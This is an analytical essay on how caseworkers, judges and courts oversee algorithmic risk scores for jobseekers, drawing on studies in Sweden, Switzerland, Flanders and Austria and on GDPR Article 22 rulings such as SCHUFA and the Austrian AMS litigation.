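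The narrower gap may not have helped anybody. Natives whose caseworkers deviated more often were less likely to be employed within six months, by about 1.6 percentage points at the average rate of deviation. Rambjer found no significant effect for immigrants. But the estimate for immigrants was also negative at six months, and the difference between the two groups is well within the margin of error, so the results do not establish that overrides harmed natives and left immigrants unaffected. If the extra places that natives received did not help them find work, equal access to those places matters less than it seems.

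### Predictions without a recommendation in Fribourg

In an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers received only a forecast of how long someone would be unemployed and had to decide what to do with it, whereas the Swedish tool recommended a category. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses the experiment, which covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014.

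At the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence and job search, and wrote down how many days she expected the search to take. The model combined her answers with the agency's records to make its own forecast. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the caseworker then saw the forecast on a coloured "barometer". Every caseworker saw the forecast in some cases and not in others, so differences between caseworkers could not distort the comparison. The agency hoped the forecasts would lead caseworkers to give more attention to people at risk of long unemployment.

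The model's forecasts were very poor. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own expectations. Both were too optimistic, the model by 65 days on average and the caseworkers by 82. In about 60% of cases the model's forecast differed from the caseworker's in the right direction, perhaps largely because it was generally less optimistic.

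Caseworkers responded to the forecasts in nearly the opposite way from that intended. When the model predicted a spell of 90 days or less, caseworkers who saw the forecast were about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month than those who did not. The increase was largest, about 13 points, when the caseworker had also expected a short spell. When the model predicted a longer spell, seeing the forecast made no clear difference. Seeing the forecasts had little effect on sanctions, programme places or the number of job applications caseworkers demanded.

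People with a short forecast also left unemployment faster if their caseworker had seen it. Their chance of finding work within three months was about 6.6 percentage points higher, with no sign that they ended up in worse jobs. The forecasts had moved effort to the wrong people if meetings should go to those who need them most, but the extra meetings may have been a good use of time if what matters is how much people benefit. The result does not show that meetings help easy cases most, though, because the forecasts were so poor that the people labelled as easy cases were hardly easier than anyone else. Extra meetings might have helped people with long forecasts just as much.

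Arni and Körtner explain the response as a way to avoid blame. If a forecast says that a jobseeker should find work within two months and he is still unemployed after six, the caseworker's supervisor may conclude that she did too little. A long forecast gives her an excuse. She therefore has most reason to put extra effort into people with short forecasts, especially if she believes that the target is within reach. Short forecasts thus expose caseworkers to blame, whereas lenient recommendations seem to have protected bail judges in Kentucky from it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright estimates that this protection increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

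The blame explanation fits most of the results, but it assumes that supervisors looked at the forecasts when they judged caseworkers, which the experiment did not measure. Supervisors in Switzerland do follow outcomes closely. Half of an office's performance index depends on how quickly people stop drawing benefits.

A rival explanation is cream-skimming, or concentrating on easy cases because they produce good results with little work. Arni and Körtner argue against it on the grounds that caseworkers who saw no forecast did not hold more meetings with the people they expected to find work soon. That is a fair objection to cream-skimming as a standing habit, but a caseworker who is unsure which cases are easy may start to favour them once a model's forecast matches her own. This would also produce the largest response where the two forecasts match. Caseworkers may also prefer to work with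 motivated people, or believe that an early push does most for someone who is nearly ready to work. The caseworkers in the experiment were not asked what they thought their effort would achieve.

### When caseworkers know more than the score

Evidence from Flanders is more favourable to caseworkers' judgement. Ernst and colleagues compared three ways of choosing people for job search counselling: by algorithm, by the jobseekers themselves and by counsellors. Counsellors appeared to know things about people's prospects that the risk score did not capture. The agency used the algorithm to assign only a small fraction of the people in the study.

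Rambjer objects that the Flemish study does not account for the effect of counsellors' own decisions on the outcomes. If counselling helps someone find work, the outcome no longer shows whether the counsellor had judged her prospects correctly. This weakens the finding, but there are other reasons to think caseworkers have useful information. Swedish caseworkers, for example, had such information about the 1,164 people who already had some work or a job about to start.

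The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Caseworkers can have information that the model lacks and still make decisions worse, if they act on weak impressions as readily as on solid facts. And knowing that someone has poor prospects is different from knowing which programme would improve them, so a Flemish counsellor might be good at judging prospects but no better than a Swedish caseworker at choosing programmes.

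Bail decisions allow a cleaner test of how people use what they know, because a good bail decision depends mainly on a good forecast. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. In a job centre, a striking event might be a jobseeker arriving late and arguing, which a caseworker will remember better than the jobseeker's ten years of steady work.

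In both the Swedish and American results, only a minority of people improved on the algorithm. This is a reason to find out whose overrides improve decisions before deciding how much freedom everyone should have. But the average Swedish caseworker made about 147 decisions in the data, of which perhaps 20 were overrides, and that is far too few to judge an individual with any confidence.

Caseworkers most lack information about benefits, but providing it did not significantly change their behaviour in a Swiss experiment in 2005. Behncke and colleagues randomly gave half the caseworkers in several employment offices a system that predicted how each jobseeker would fare in different programmes, and left all the decisions to them. J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, a summary by a research network, gives the sample as 35,390 jobseekers. According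 to Behncke and colleagues, the caseworkers either ignored the system or were too confident in their own experience.

Disagreement about goals may have contributed. In a Swiss survey they cite, about 40% of caseworkers said their main goal for people with few qualifications was to improve the client's personal situation, 35% named lasting employment and 25% named a quick return to work. Swiss law gave most weight to a quick return and none to personal wellbeing. A caseworker who ignores a system built around employment may be sensibly pursuing her own goal. The agency can object to that goal, but it should not treat her decision to ignore the system as an error in prediction.

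Behncke and colleagues argue that caseworkers with full discretion may ignore the system, while strict limits waste their knowledge and undermine their motivation. They recommend giving caseworkers incentives to follow the predictions, at least while an agency is testing a system. Such incentives would make it easier to learn whether the predictions are any good, but would also make caseworkers less willing to depart from bad ones. In Fribourg, where the forecasts were worse than the caseworkers' own, following them could have led to worse decisions.

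None of these studies varied the explanation. The Fribourg and 2005 experiments varied whether caseworkers saw predictions at all, and the Swedish, Flemish and bail studies compared people's decisions with an algorithm's. Rambjer's account differs from Berman and colleagues' on whether Swedish caseworkers already had a ranked list of factors in 2022, but either way her study did not compare caseworkers with and without a list. An explanation, if it had helped at all, would most likely have helped with overrides out of programmes, where the caseworker has to judge whether someone can manage alone. The more numerous overrides into intensive support depended on whether the support would work, and a list of reasons for someone's risk would have done little to help caseworkers judge that.

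## Explanations as legitimation

An explanation can change how people regard the tool without improving a single override. Caseworkers may complain less, and a judge may be satisfied by reasons in the file. This is legitimation, which makes a system acceptable whether or not anyone catches its errors. *The politics of algorithmic profiling of unemployed* (2025) traces the arguments over a Danish profiling tool from 2014 to 2022 and finds that people defended and attacked it on five grounds: accuracy, efficiency, equity, privacy and discretion. An agency can win an argument on any of these grounds without helping a caseworker recognise a wrong score.

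### A test for legitimation

An explanation mainly legitimates risk scores if it makes people more accepting of the scores, or more confident in them, but no better at detecting wrong ones. Testing this requires measuring people's acceptance or confidence as well as their sensitivity (d′), which is how well they distinguish wrong scores from correct ones, and not just their hit rate.

Some of the experiments already described showed legitimation. Retired police officers trusted a policing tool more without deciding better, and counsellors in the job-centre experiment sometimes became more confident without a matching rise in accuracy. The result for the law school questions was the opposite. Many studies cannbe classified because the researchers measured only trust. It is also hard to show that detection of wrong advice stayed the same. Even the car-price experiment, with about 960 decisions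 on wrong advice, could not rule out a small improvement.

Explanations can legitimate risk scores even when the agency does not intend to deceive anyone. It can show caseworkers an accurate list of factors in good faith, and the caseworkers may then trust the scores more without catching more errors.

The resulting acceptance isn't always a mistake. A tool's legitimacy is deserved when people accept it for good reasons, such as a record of accurate forecasts or an effective procedure for correcting errors. If caseworkers distrust a tool that forecasts much better than they do, an explanation that only persuades them to accept it could still help jobseekers. Failing the test therefore doesn't make an explanation bad, but it does mean that the agency can't count it as oversight. The agency then has to justify the tool on its own merits, as if nobody were checking it.

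### Empty and misleading explanations

In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people placed more trust in recommendations that came with explanations, even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Green (2022) cites this experiment in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, along with two studies from 2021 in which explanations increased trust in wrong recommendations, and another in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

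If an empty explanation persuades people, they must be responding partly to the mere presence of an explanation. Real explanations may still be useful, and so may empty ones, since random highlighting seemed to help people spot fake hotel reviews. Misleading explanations are more worrying. The faulty bar charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment drew people towards the wrong ratings, although misleading explanations could in principle reveal the error.

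### Green's case against human oversight

Green criticizes human oversight policies in general, including those that recommend explanations. He surveyed 41 policy documents, from data protection laws to manuals for American risk tools, that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen insist on human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Several of those seven recommend explanations as a way to achieve it. Green argues that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the policies still make flawed tools acceptable and shift blame for the resulting harm to frontline staff.

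Green supports the first premise with research into automation bias and harmful overrides, and with a structural problem that Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check the machine. Green thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one.

That is true of a caseworker who has only the model's inputs to go on, but she may know more than that. She can correct the model if she knows something decisive in a few cases, such as that a jobseeker is about to start a job, even if its forecasts are generally better than hers. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors. He also accepts that better design could improve oversight, though by an unknown amount. His premise is too strong as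 a claim about what people can do, but it is a sound objection to policies that assume, without checking, that oversight will work.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written list of concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He argues that officials who do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

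This leaves out tools that work well in most cases and fail in a recognisable few. One example is an employment model that has no data on signed contracts. Abandoning it would mean going back to caseworkers' unaided forecasts, which tend to be worse. The evidence that oversight policies legitimised these tools is also incomplete, because it would have to show that people would otherwise have rejected them. *Loomis* comes close, because the court made discretion a condition of its approval. Most of the other documents show that officials offered human oversight as a reassurance, but not whether it reassured anyone.

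Green's main example for the third premise is a case in which Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said the technology had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the police leadership had chosen to use it.

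The investigators could also have been at fault, but blaming them does not excuse the people who bought the system. Blame can also shift away from frontline staff, as it seems to have done for the bail judges in Kentucky. An algorithm may therefore expose frontline staff to blame or protect them from it, depending on who investigates a mistake and which records they examine. Green is still right, in a narrower sense, that a duty to oversee gives managers somebody to blame, even if the oversight works. He proposes making agencies justify a tool in public before they adopt it.

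### Austria's "second opinion"

Green cites Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), as an agency that praised its algorithm as objective but answered criticism by pointing to the caseworker's role. AMS announced the system in October 2018 and began testing it the next month. It planned to use the system nationwide from July 2020, then postponed this to 2021, but the data protection authority halted it and the dispute went to the courts.

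The system estimated two probabilities for each jobseeker and sorted people into three groups:

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High prospects | At least a 66% chance of three months' unsubsidised work within seven months | Little support, few long courses |
| Medium prospects | Everyone else | Most of the spending on programmes |
| Low prospects | Less than a 25% chance of six months' unsubsidised work within two years | Counselling from an outside organisation, fewer expensive programmes |

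Fixed rules changed some of these results. For instance, nobody under 25 could be in the low group, and adults with a promise of a job went into the high group.

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech, Fischer et al., 2020) reconstructs the system from official documents. The company that built the model did not mention in its first technical paper how caseworkers would use it. The description of the model as a "second opinion" came in a second paper in May 2019, after public bodies had begun asking questions. AMS also expected caseworkers to make up for the model's weaknesses, for example by considering motivation and social skills, which the model did not measure. Allhutter and colleagues call this role a "social corrective".

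A forecast can be both accurate and fallible, but the two descriptions placed conflicting demands on caseworkers. AMS wanted the model to make counselling faster. It also wanted caseworkers to discuss each result with the jobseeker, correct it where necessary and explain the correction, which took time in meetings that were already short. Even the company that built the model warned against treating its forecast, intended as a second opinion, as the first opinion.

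The accuracy figures also gave an incomplete picture of the model's errors. In *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a reply to Austria's equal treatment ombud, AMS reported that at least 80% of the people it put in the high-prospects group reached the target and at least 85% of those in the low-prospects group missed theirs. This measure, called precision, does not count people the model should have put in a group but did not. Suppose 30 of 100 jobseekers will find work quickly. One model labels 30 people as having high prospects and is right about 24. Another labels only 10 and is right about 8. Both have a precision of 80%, but the first makes 12 errors (6 people wrongly labelled and 6 missed) and the second makes 24 (2 wrongly labelled and 22 missed).

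AMS acknowledged that it had set the cutoffs to reach these levels of precision. According to Allhutter and colleagues, it also chose them so that errors would be concentrated in the medium group, where misclassified people would lose the least support. That aim is defensible, but the developers' paper gave no precision figure for the medium group, so caseworkers did not know how often to doubt a medium result.

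### Could the system discriminate?

The model's inputs included gender, age, citizenship, health and, for women only, caring responsibilities. In the developers' published example, being a woman lowered the score. Johannes Kopf, an AMS board member, replied that the system took the reality of the labour market into account but "logically it cannot discriminate itself", according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' critical summary of its research on the algorithm.

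Kopf is right that a model does not create a disadvantage by measuring it. But AMS used the measurement to decide who would get which support, and that decision can discriminate even if every forecast is correct. Sweden's tool directed people with the poorest prospects to intensive support, while in Austria a low forecast could exclude them from expensive training. An accurate estimate of a group's disadvantage can therefore help or harm the group, depending on how the agency chose to use it.

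The charge is weaker for women as a group than the public debate suggested. AMS told the ombud that women were overrepresented in the medium group, which was to get the most support, and underrepresented in the other two. Older people and refugees were overrepresented in the low group. AMS kept a separate budget for older people, but refugees were no longer a priority group under the minister's targets, so refugees seem to have had the most to lose.

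### What Austrian caseworkers saw

According to *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of AMS training slides, the system would show caseworkers the two probabilities, the group and a short text naming characteristics that were especially relevant among people with similar careers. A separate field let the caseworker change the group and give a reason.

AMS gave three different accounts of that short text. It told the ombud that the characteristics largely determined a person's prospects. Its *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a December 2019 script for answering jobseekers' questions, tells caseworkers to offer the two criteria that had the strongest effect on the result. But Marte-Huainigg warns in her slides that the characteristics are not the cause of the classification. She may have meant only that no single characteristic decides the result, or that the model deals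 in correlations. Even so, a caseworker who had read both the script and the slides would not have known whether the text explained the score.

About 30% of jobseekers would have had no such text, because the system produced it only for people with complete records. Those with incomplete records were young people, recent immigrants and people with fragmented careers. The model had the least information about them, so their scores may have needed checking most.

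The display also had useful features. Caseworkers would have seen the probabilities, which Swedish caseworkers did not, and so could have noticed when someone was just below a cutoff. According to the slides, a wrong entry, such as an outdated job promise, could distort the forecast, and a database record might help with unclear cases. The example record, for a 42-year-old electrical technician in Salzburg with probabilities of 25% and 36%, listed the value of each input, so a caseworker could have used such a record to find a mistake. However, AMS recalculated existing cases only once a month, so she could not have corrected an entry and immediately seen whether the person's group changed, as caseworkers in Sweden could.

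The agency's performance targets did not fit the idea of a second opinion either. According to Marte-Huainigg, the 2020 targets used only the groups assigned by the computer. If a caseworker moved someone from the medium group to the low group, that person would apparently still have counted as medium when the agency measured the success of its training.

Under the script, if a jobseeker asked why the caseworker rated his chances so poorly, she was to reply that the rating was the result of a calculation, not her personal assessment. If he asked whether the forecasts were always right, she was to say that they were right about 80% of the time and that caseworkers made the final decision anyway. Both answers were true. Together they let the agency treat the score as nobody's opinion and the decision as the caseworker's, which is the arrangement Green describes. A brochure from the Sozialministerium,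 Austria's social ministry, similarly presented the model's estimate as an addition to the caseworker's own impression.

Nobody measured whether these materials helped caseworkers detect wrong scores, so the test for legitimation cannot settle the Austrian case. The evidence concerns design and public argument. Allhutter and colleagues relied on documents written before the planned launch and did not interview caseworkers. They based their warning that staff might come to accept the results without scrutiny on Poland's experience. Still, the materials prepared caseworkers better for answering objections than for finding errors, because they included a response to the charge of discrimination but no explanation of the scores given to people with the thinnest records.

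The effort was only partly successful as legitimation. Austria's ombudsman board praised AMS for trying to be transparent, but the public controversy continued and the regulator stepped in. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that Polish policymakers had used a simpler defence, contrasting an "objective" tool with officials' "subjective" judgement. In France, profiling gained acceptance without open debate, according to Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi. The French case suggests that an agency may be able to make a tool acceptable without explaining it, by leaving people little occasion to object.

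### Explanations for people other than the caseworker

All this assumes that the caseworker is the person an explanation should help. A defender of explanations can reply that they also serve jobseekers, auditors, courts and journalists, who may find errors with an explanation even if it doesn't help caseworkers.

The Austrian case supports this reply by showing that an explanation published to reassure the public can help an agency's critics. Critics learned that the model lowered women's scores, and counted caring responsibilities only for women, because the developers had published an example of the model with its weights. No caseworker could have discovered either fact from one jobseeker's file. The publication omitted the weights and error rates for most of the system's 96 models, but it gave people outside the agency something specific to dispute.

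Jobseekers know their own circumstances, so a jobseeker who can see what the agency has recorded about her may be the best person to find a mistake. But she cannot override the score, so she needs to understand the decision well enough to challenge it, and she needs access to someone who can change it.

The Swedish letters gave her little help with this. Berman examined them in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*. People who got a place in Prepare and match received a letter saying that the agency had compared their information with statistics to assess how near they were to the job market. The letter then named the four factors that had contributed most, such as length of unemployment and city of residence. People the agency turned down got a written statement only if they asked for one.

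A jobseeker could not tell from the letter how the agency had reached its decision. The wording suggested that the agency had used statistics to judge whether the programme suited her, but the model only predicted her chance of finding work and did not take the programme into account. The letter also named the factors without giving their values. For example, it might list her unemployment history but not how many days the agency had recorded, so she could not notice if the number was wrong.

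Some letters could mislead their readers. Berman describes a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance of finding work. The tool rates this person as too close to the job market for the programme. Age lowered the estimate, but the letter would list it among the factors behind the decision, as if being 50 had made the person easier to employ. Someone who wanted to appeal might then argue against a reason the agency never had.

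The letters also made the decision look more personal than it was. Software filled in a template, and the agency told caseworkers not to change the text. Yet each letter referred to what "we" had assessed and carried a caseworker's signature. A reader could easily believe that the caseworker had weighed the four factors and written the reasons herself.

Berman analysed the wording and did not test it on jobseekers, so we cannot tell from the study how many people misunderstood their letters. Some factors are easy to interpret. A person who is told that being out of work for a month made her "near" the job market will probably guess correctly what the agency meant. But even a jobseeker who understood the letter would have had trouble getting a refusal changed. The caseworker had to take the case to a special working group, and some caseworkers were reluctant to do so because the group rarely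 made exceptions.

Berman suggests a letter that describes the tool's role, mentions the agency's current admission criteria and, if the caseworker agrees with the result, says so. It would omit the ranked factors because the ranking method is unreliable. This would be more honest, but a jobseeker still couldn't find mistakes in her data. An unranked list of what the agency had recorded about her would let her point out errors, such as a warehouse job she never had.

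## What the law counts as human oversight

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, the same risk score can be lawful or forbidden depending on what the caseworker does with it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health or their performance at work. A jobseeker risk score fits that definition.

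The GDPR allows solely automated decisions in three situations: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when the person explicitly consents, and when EU or national law permits the decision and contains suitable safeguards. An employment service doesn't normally decide under a contract, and consent means little from someone who depends on the service's help, so in practice the service needs a law that permits the decision. If the score uses health data, as the Austrian one did, the service must also show a substantial public interest.

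None of this applies if the caseworker contributes enough that the decision is no longer solely automated. An agency therefore has a strong legal reason to keep a caseworker in the process, but a much weaker one to check whether she catches errors.

In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines meant to rule out token human involvement. The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities regard a decision as solely automated if staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, but they did not specify how much influence is enough.

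### When a score is already a decision

The EU Court of Justice considered that question in a case about credit. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and pointed out that lenders made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused credit when the score was too low.

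Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, quotes the EU court's reasoning at length in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). Article 22 applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. A narrower reading would have left people without protection, because SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score by saying it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

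After this ruling, an agency can no longer escape Article 22 just by having a person sign each decision. The test is how far the decision depends on the score. The court set no threshold, but it accepted evidence of what banks did with low scores. On that kind of evidence, the use of Poland's system, in which caseworkers accepted 99.4% of profiles, looks much closer to the banks' practice than the use of Sweden's tool, which had an override rate of 13.5% in 2022.

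Agreement with the score is an imperfect measure of its influence, because a caseworker might have made the same decision without it. A better test is whether she would have treated the same jobseeker differently given a different score. By that test, the recommendation seems not to have determined borderline cases in Sweden, where Rambjer found no abrupt change in caseworkers' choices at the tool's cutoff. But no caseworker moved anyone into job search assistance against the recommendation, so the score may well have been decisive for a jobseeker who wanted a private coach but whom the tool had marked for independent search.

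The Swedish case also shows that Article 22 is a limited standard of oversight, because it has little bearing on whether caseworkers depart from the right scores. If caseworkers are free to depart from a score and often do, the decision is probably theirs in law, even if their overrides make decisions worse, as Rambjer estimates they did. Article 22 mostly concerns the second premise of the argument from explanation to oversight, that caseworkers are willing and free to depart from the score.

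### The Austrian ban and its reversals

AMS, Austria's employment service, planned to make its system for sorting jobseekers into three groups compulsory from 1 January 2021. Austria's courts spent five years on whether caseworkers would really decide which group a jobseeker belonged to. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) examines the case as an example of the risks such systems pose to data protection, transparency and procedural fairness, but the litigation was almost entirely about data protection.

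The data protection authority banned the system on 16 August 2020, with effect from the planned launch date, unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It objected mainly that the statute governing AMS described the agency's tasks but did not authorise this kind of profiling. It argued that profiling creates new information about a person, beyond the input data, and that the law must mention this expressly.

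The authority also thought the system breached Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers, but thought the guidelines did not bind AMS and that nobody outside AMS could check whether staff followed them. It could not rule out that some decisions would rest on the profile alone.

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. In its view, Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention. Binding guidelines within AMS required caseworkers to discuss the result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and make the final decision.

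The authority had also argued that shorter meetings might lead caseworkers to adopt the computed result routinely. The court declined to examine this, holding that whether AMS made sure that staff used the processing properly was separate from whether the processing was lawful, and was not before the court. It thus excluded evidence of how caseworkers use the score in practice, which would matter most for oversight.

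The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the SCHUFA ruling and gave judgment two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It agreed with AMS about the legal basis for using the data. The statute lists the kinds of data AMS may process and ties them to its tasks, so jobseekers can foresee that AMS will use the data to estimate their prospects. The GDPR does not require a separate law for each type of processing.

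The court agreed with the authority that the lower court had asked the wrong question about Article 22. Calculating a jobseeker's prospects would itself be an automated decision if the result decisively determined the person's group and the grouping significantly affected them. The caseworker's final say would not change this, since the bank in the SCHUFA case also had the final say. Training and instructions might show that the group did not depend exclusively on the score, but they did not rule out that the score was decisive.

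The judgment left open whether the Austrian score was decisive. The lower court had not established what other information caseworkers took into account, how much weight they gave it, or how they were supposed to use the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof therefore sent the case back for a hearing. It added that the AMS statute evidently contained no provision authorising an automated decision of this kind, so AMS would have had great difficulty if the score had been found decisive.

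The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, in its reasoning on Article 22, gives a good reason to apply the SCHUFA ruling to an employment service, which is that a merely formal separation between the score and the decision should not defeat the protection. The court does not address a possible objection. In SCHUFA, the EU court was worried about a gap between two organisations, one that calculates the score and one that uses it. AMS did both, so it could not have avoided giving an explanation by pointing to somebody else. But the danger that a formal separation will defeat the protection is at least as great when both steps take place inside one agency.

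### What persuaded the court in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of AMS, this time with a fuller account of what caseworkers were supposed to do. PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, describes the 30-page ruling in some detail. The court found that caseworkers' involvement was substantive because:

- a personal interview came before every assessment
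- caseworkers had training in assessing prospects independently, and were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the computed value when their own assessment differed
- the software could not overwrite a caseworker's correction
- caseworkers could see an explanation of the classification, and each regional office had a person who could check the plausibility of a doubtful result
- AMS monitored how often caseworkers changed results, so that it could step in if they accepted them routinely
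- jobseekers could complain to an ombudsman, and caseworkers had to record disagreements.

Some of this would probably have helped caseworkers. The system recorded education in only three levels, the highest being a school-leaving certificate, so a caseworker told to look at qualifications more closely would have known one place where the model was likely to go wrong. The training also named circumstances the model ignored, such as debt, housing problems and motivation. This is useful general information about the model. Locking corrections is useful too, because the next monthly update would otherwise erase them.

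The court seems to have given the explanation more credit than it deserves. The short text would have been missing for about 30% of jobseekers and, according to AMS's own training slides, did not give the cause of the classification. A caseworker can be free to override a score that has no explanation, and adding one does not give her that freedom if the agency discourages overrides. The explanation helped make the system acceptable to the court, although nobody had shown that it helped caseworkers find errors.

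Nearly all the evidence in PPC Land's account concerns rules, training and software. The account gives no figures on how often caseworkers in the pilot changed a result, how long they spent on each case or whether their changes were right. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt automated recommendations. The court replied that there were "no indications" that caseworkers would treat the score as decisive, given the agency's clear instructions and controls.

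This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a lack of indications means little unless somebody has looked for them. The EU court had stressed in the SCHUFA ruling that whoever processes personal data must be able to prove compliance with the GDPR's principles. Polish caseworkers were in a similar position on paper to the Austrian ones, with the final say and a button for changing the profile, but they hardly ever changed it. The Austrian agency also based its 2020 performance targets only on the groups the computer assigned, which suggested that caseworkers' corrections would count for little.

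In the court's defence, the authority had banned the system before its compulsory use began, so there was no ordinary use to examine. A pilot had run since late 2018, but it was voluntary, and caseworkers who choose to try a tool may treat it differently from those who have to use it. The authority's evidence was also general, because it came from research on other people using other systems. That research can't establish that AMS caseworkers would defer to this one, and the amount of deference varies widely between experiments.

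By the time of the ruling, there was probably little left to examine. AMS had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, put the loss at about €2.5 million and said the agency would not revive the project. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* also calls the project definitively dead. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the decision as supporting continued use of the tool, even though the tool no longer existed.

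Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, adds that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. The ruling gives other agencies a list of safeguards that one court found sufficient. It provides little evidence about whether those safeguards work, because no caseworker ever used the system under the planned compulsory regime.

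### The right to know how a decision came about

Whether Article 22 applies also matters to jobseekers, because their right to an explanation partly depends on it. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions that fall under Article 22, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

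The EU Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated credit check had found her a poor risk. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough.

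The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. The Swedish shop assistant, for example, could be told that she would have received a place in the programme if she had been out of work for another three months. She would learn more from this than from a list of four factors without values or directions, but it would reveal a wrong entry only if the example happened to include that entry.

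If the company claims that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The Swedish agency, which refused researchers access to its model, might face a similar demand if Article 22 applied to its tool.

Getting an answer can take years, which is too long for a jobseeker who has been refused a training place. In one Austrian case, a man asked a company in April 2021 what data it held about him, and his dispute was still before the courts when the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) annulled a ruling on it.

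The more successfully an employment agency argues that its caseworkers make the decisions, the weaker a jobseeker's claim to an explanation of the score becomes. Article 15 leaves some room for a wider reading, because it requires the information "at least" when Article 22 applies. On a narrow reading, though, a jobseeker has less right to learn how the score works if the caseworker gives it real thought before following it than if the caseworker never looks at the file.

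The ordinary right to see and correct one's data does not depend on Article 22. A jobseeker can use it to find out that the agency has recorded a warehouse job she never had. Seeing the data may help her catch errors more than an explanation of the score's logic would. But she has to ask to see her data, and many people will not know that a score affected their case.

### Proposed changes and the British test

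The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, including to Article 22. The new text would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are permitted, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help lenders and insurers more than employment services, which depend on legislation rather than contracts. The word "solely" would remain, so there would still be a question of how much a caseworker has to do for a decision not to count as solely automated.

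Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, expected in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the EU's governments and Parliament would negotiate for at least two to three years. If that is right, a new Article 22 is unlikely before the end of 2027.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. A caseworker's signature is therefore not enough by itself to count as meaningful involvement. The test resembles the question in the SCHUFA case of how strongly somebody draws on a score. Ministers can also define meaningful involvement by regulation for particular kinds of cases.

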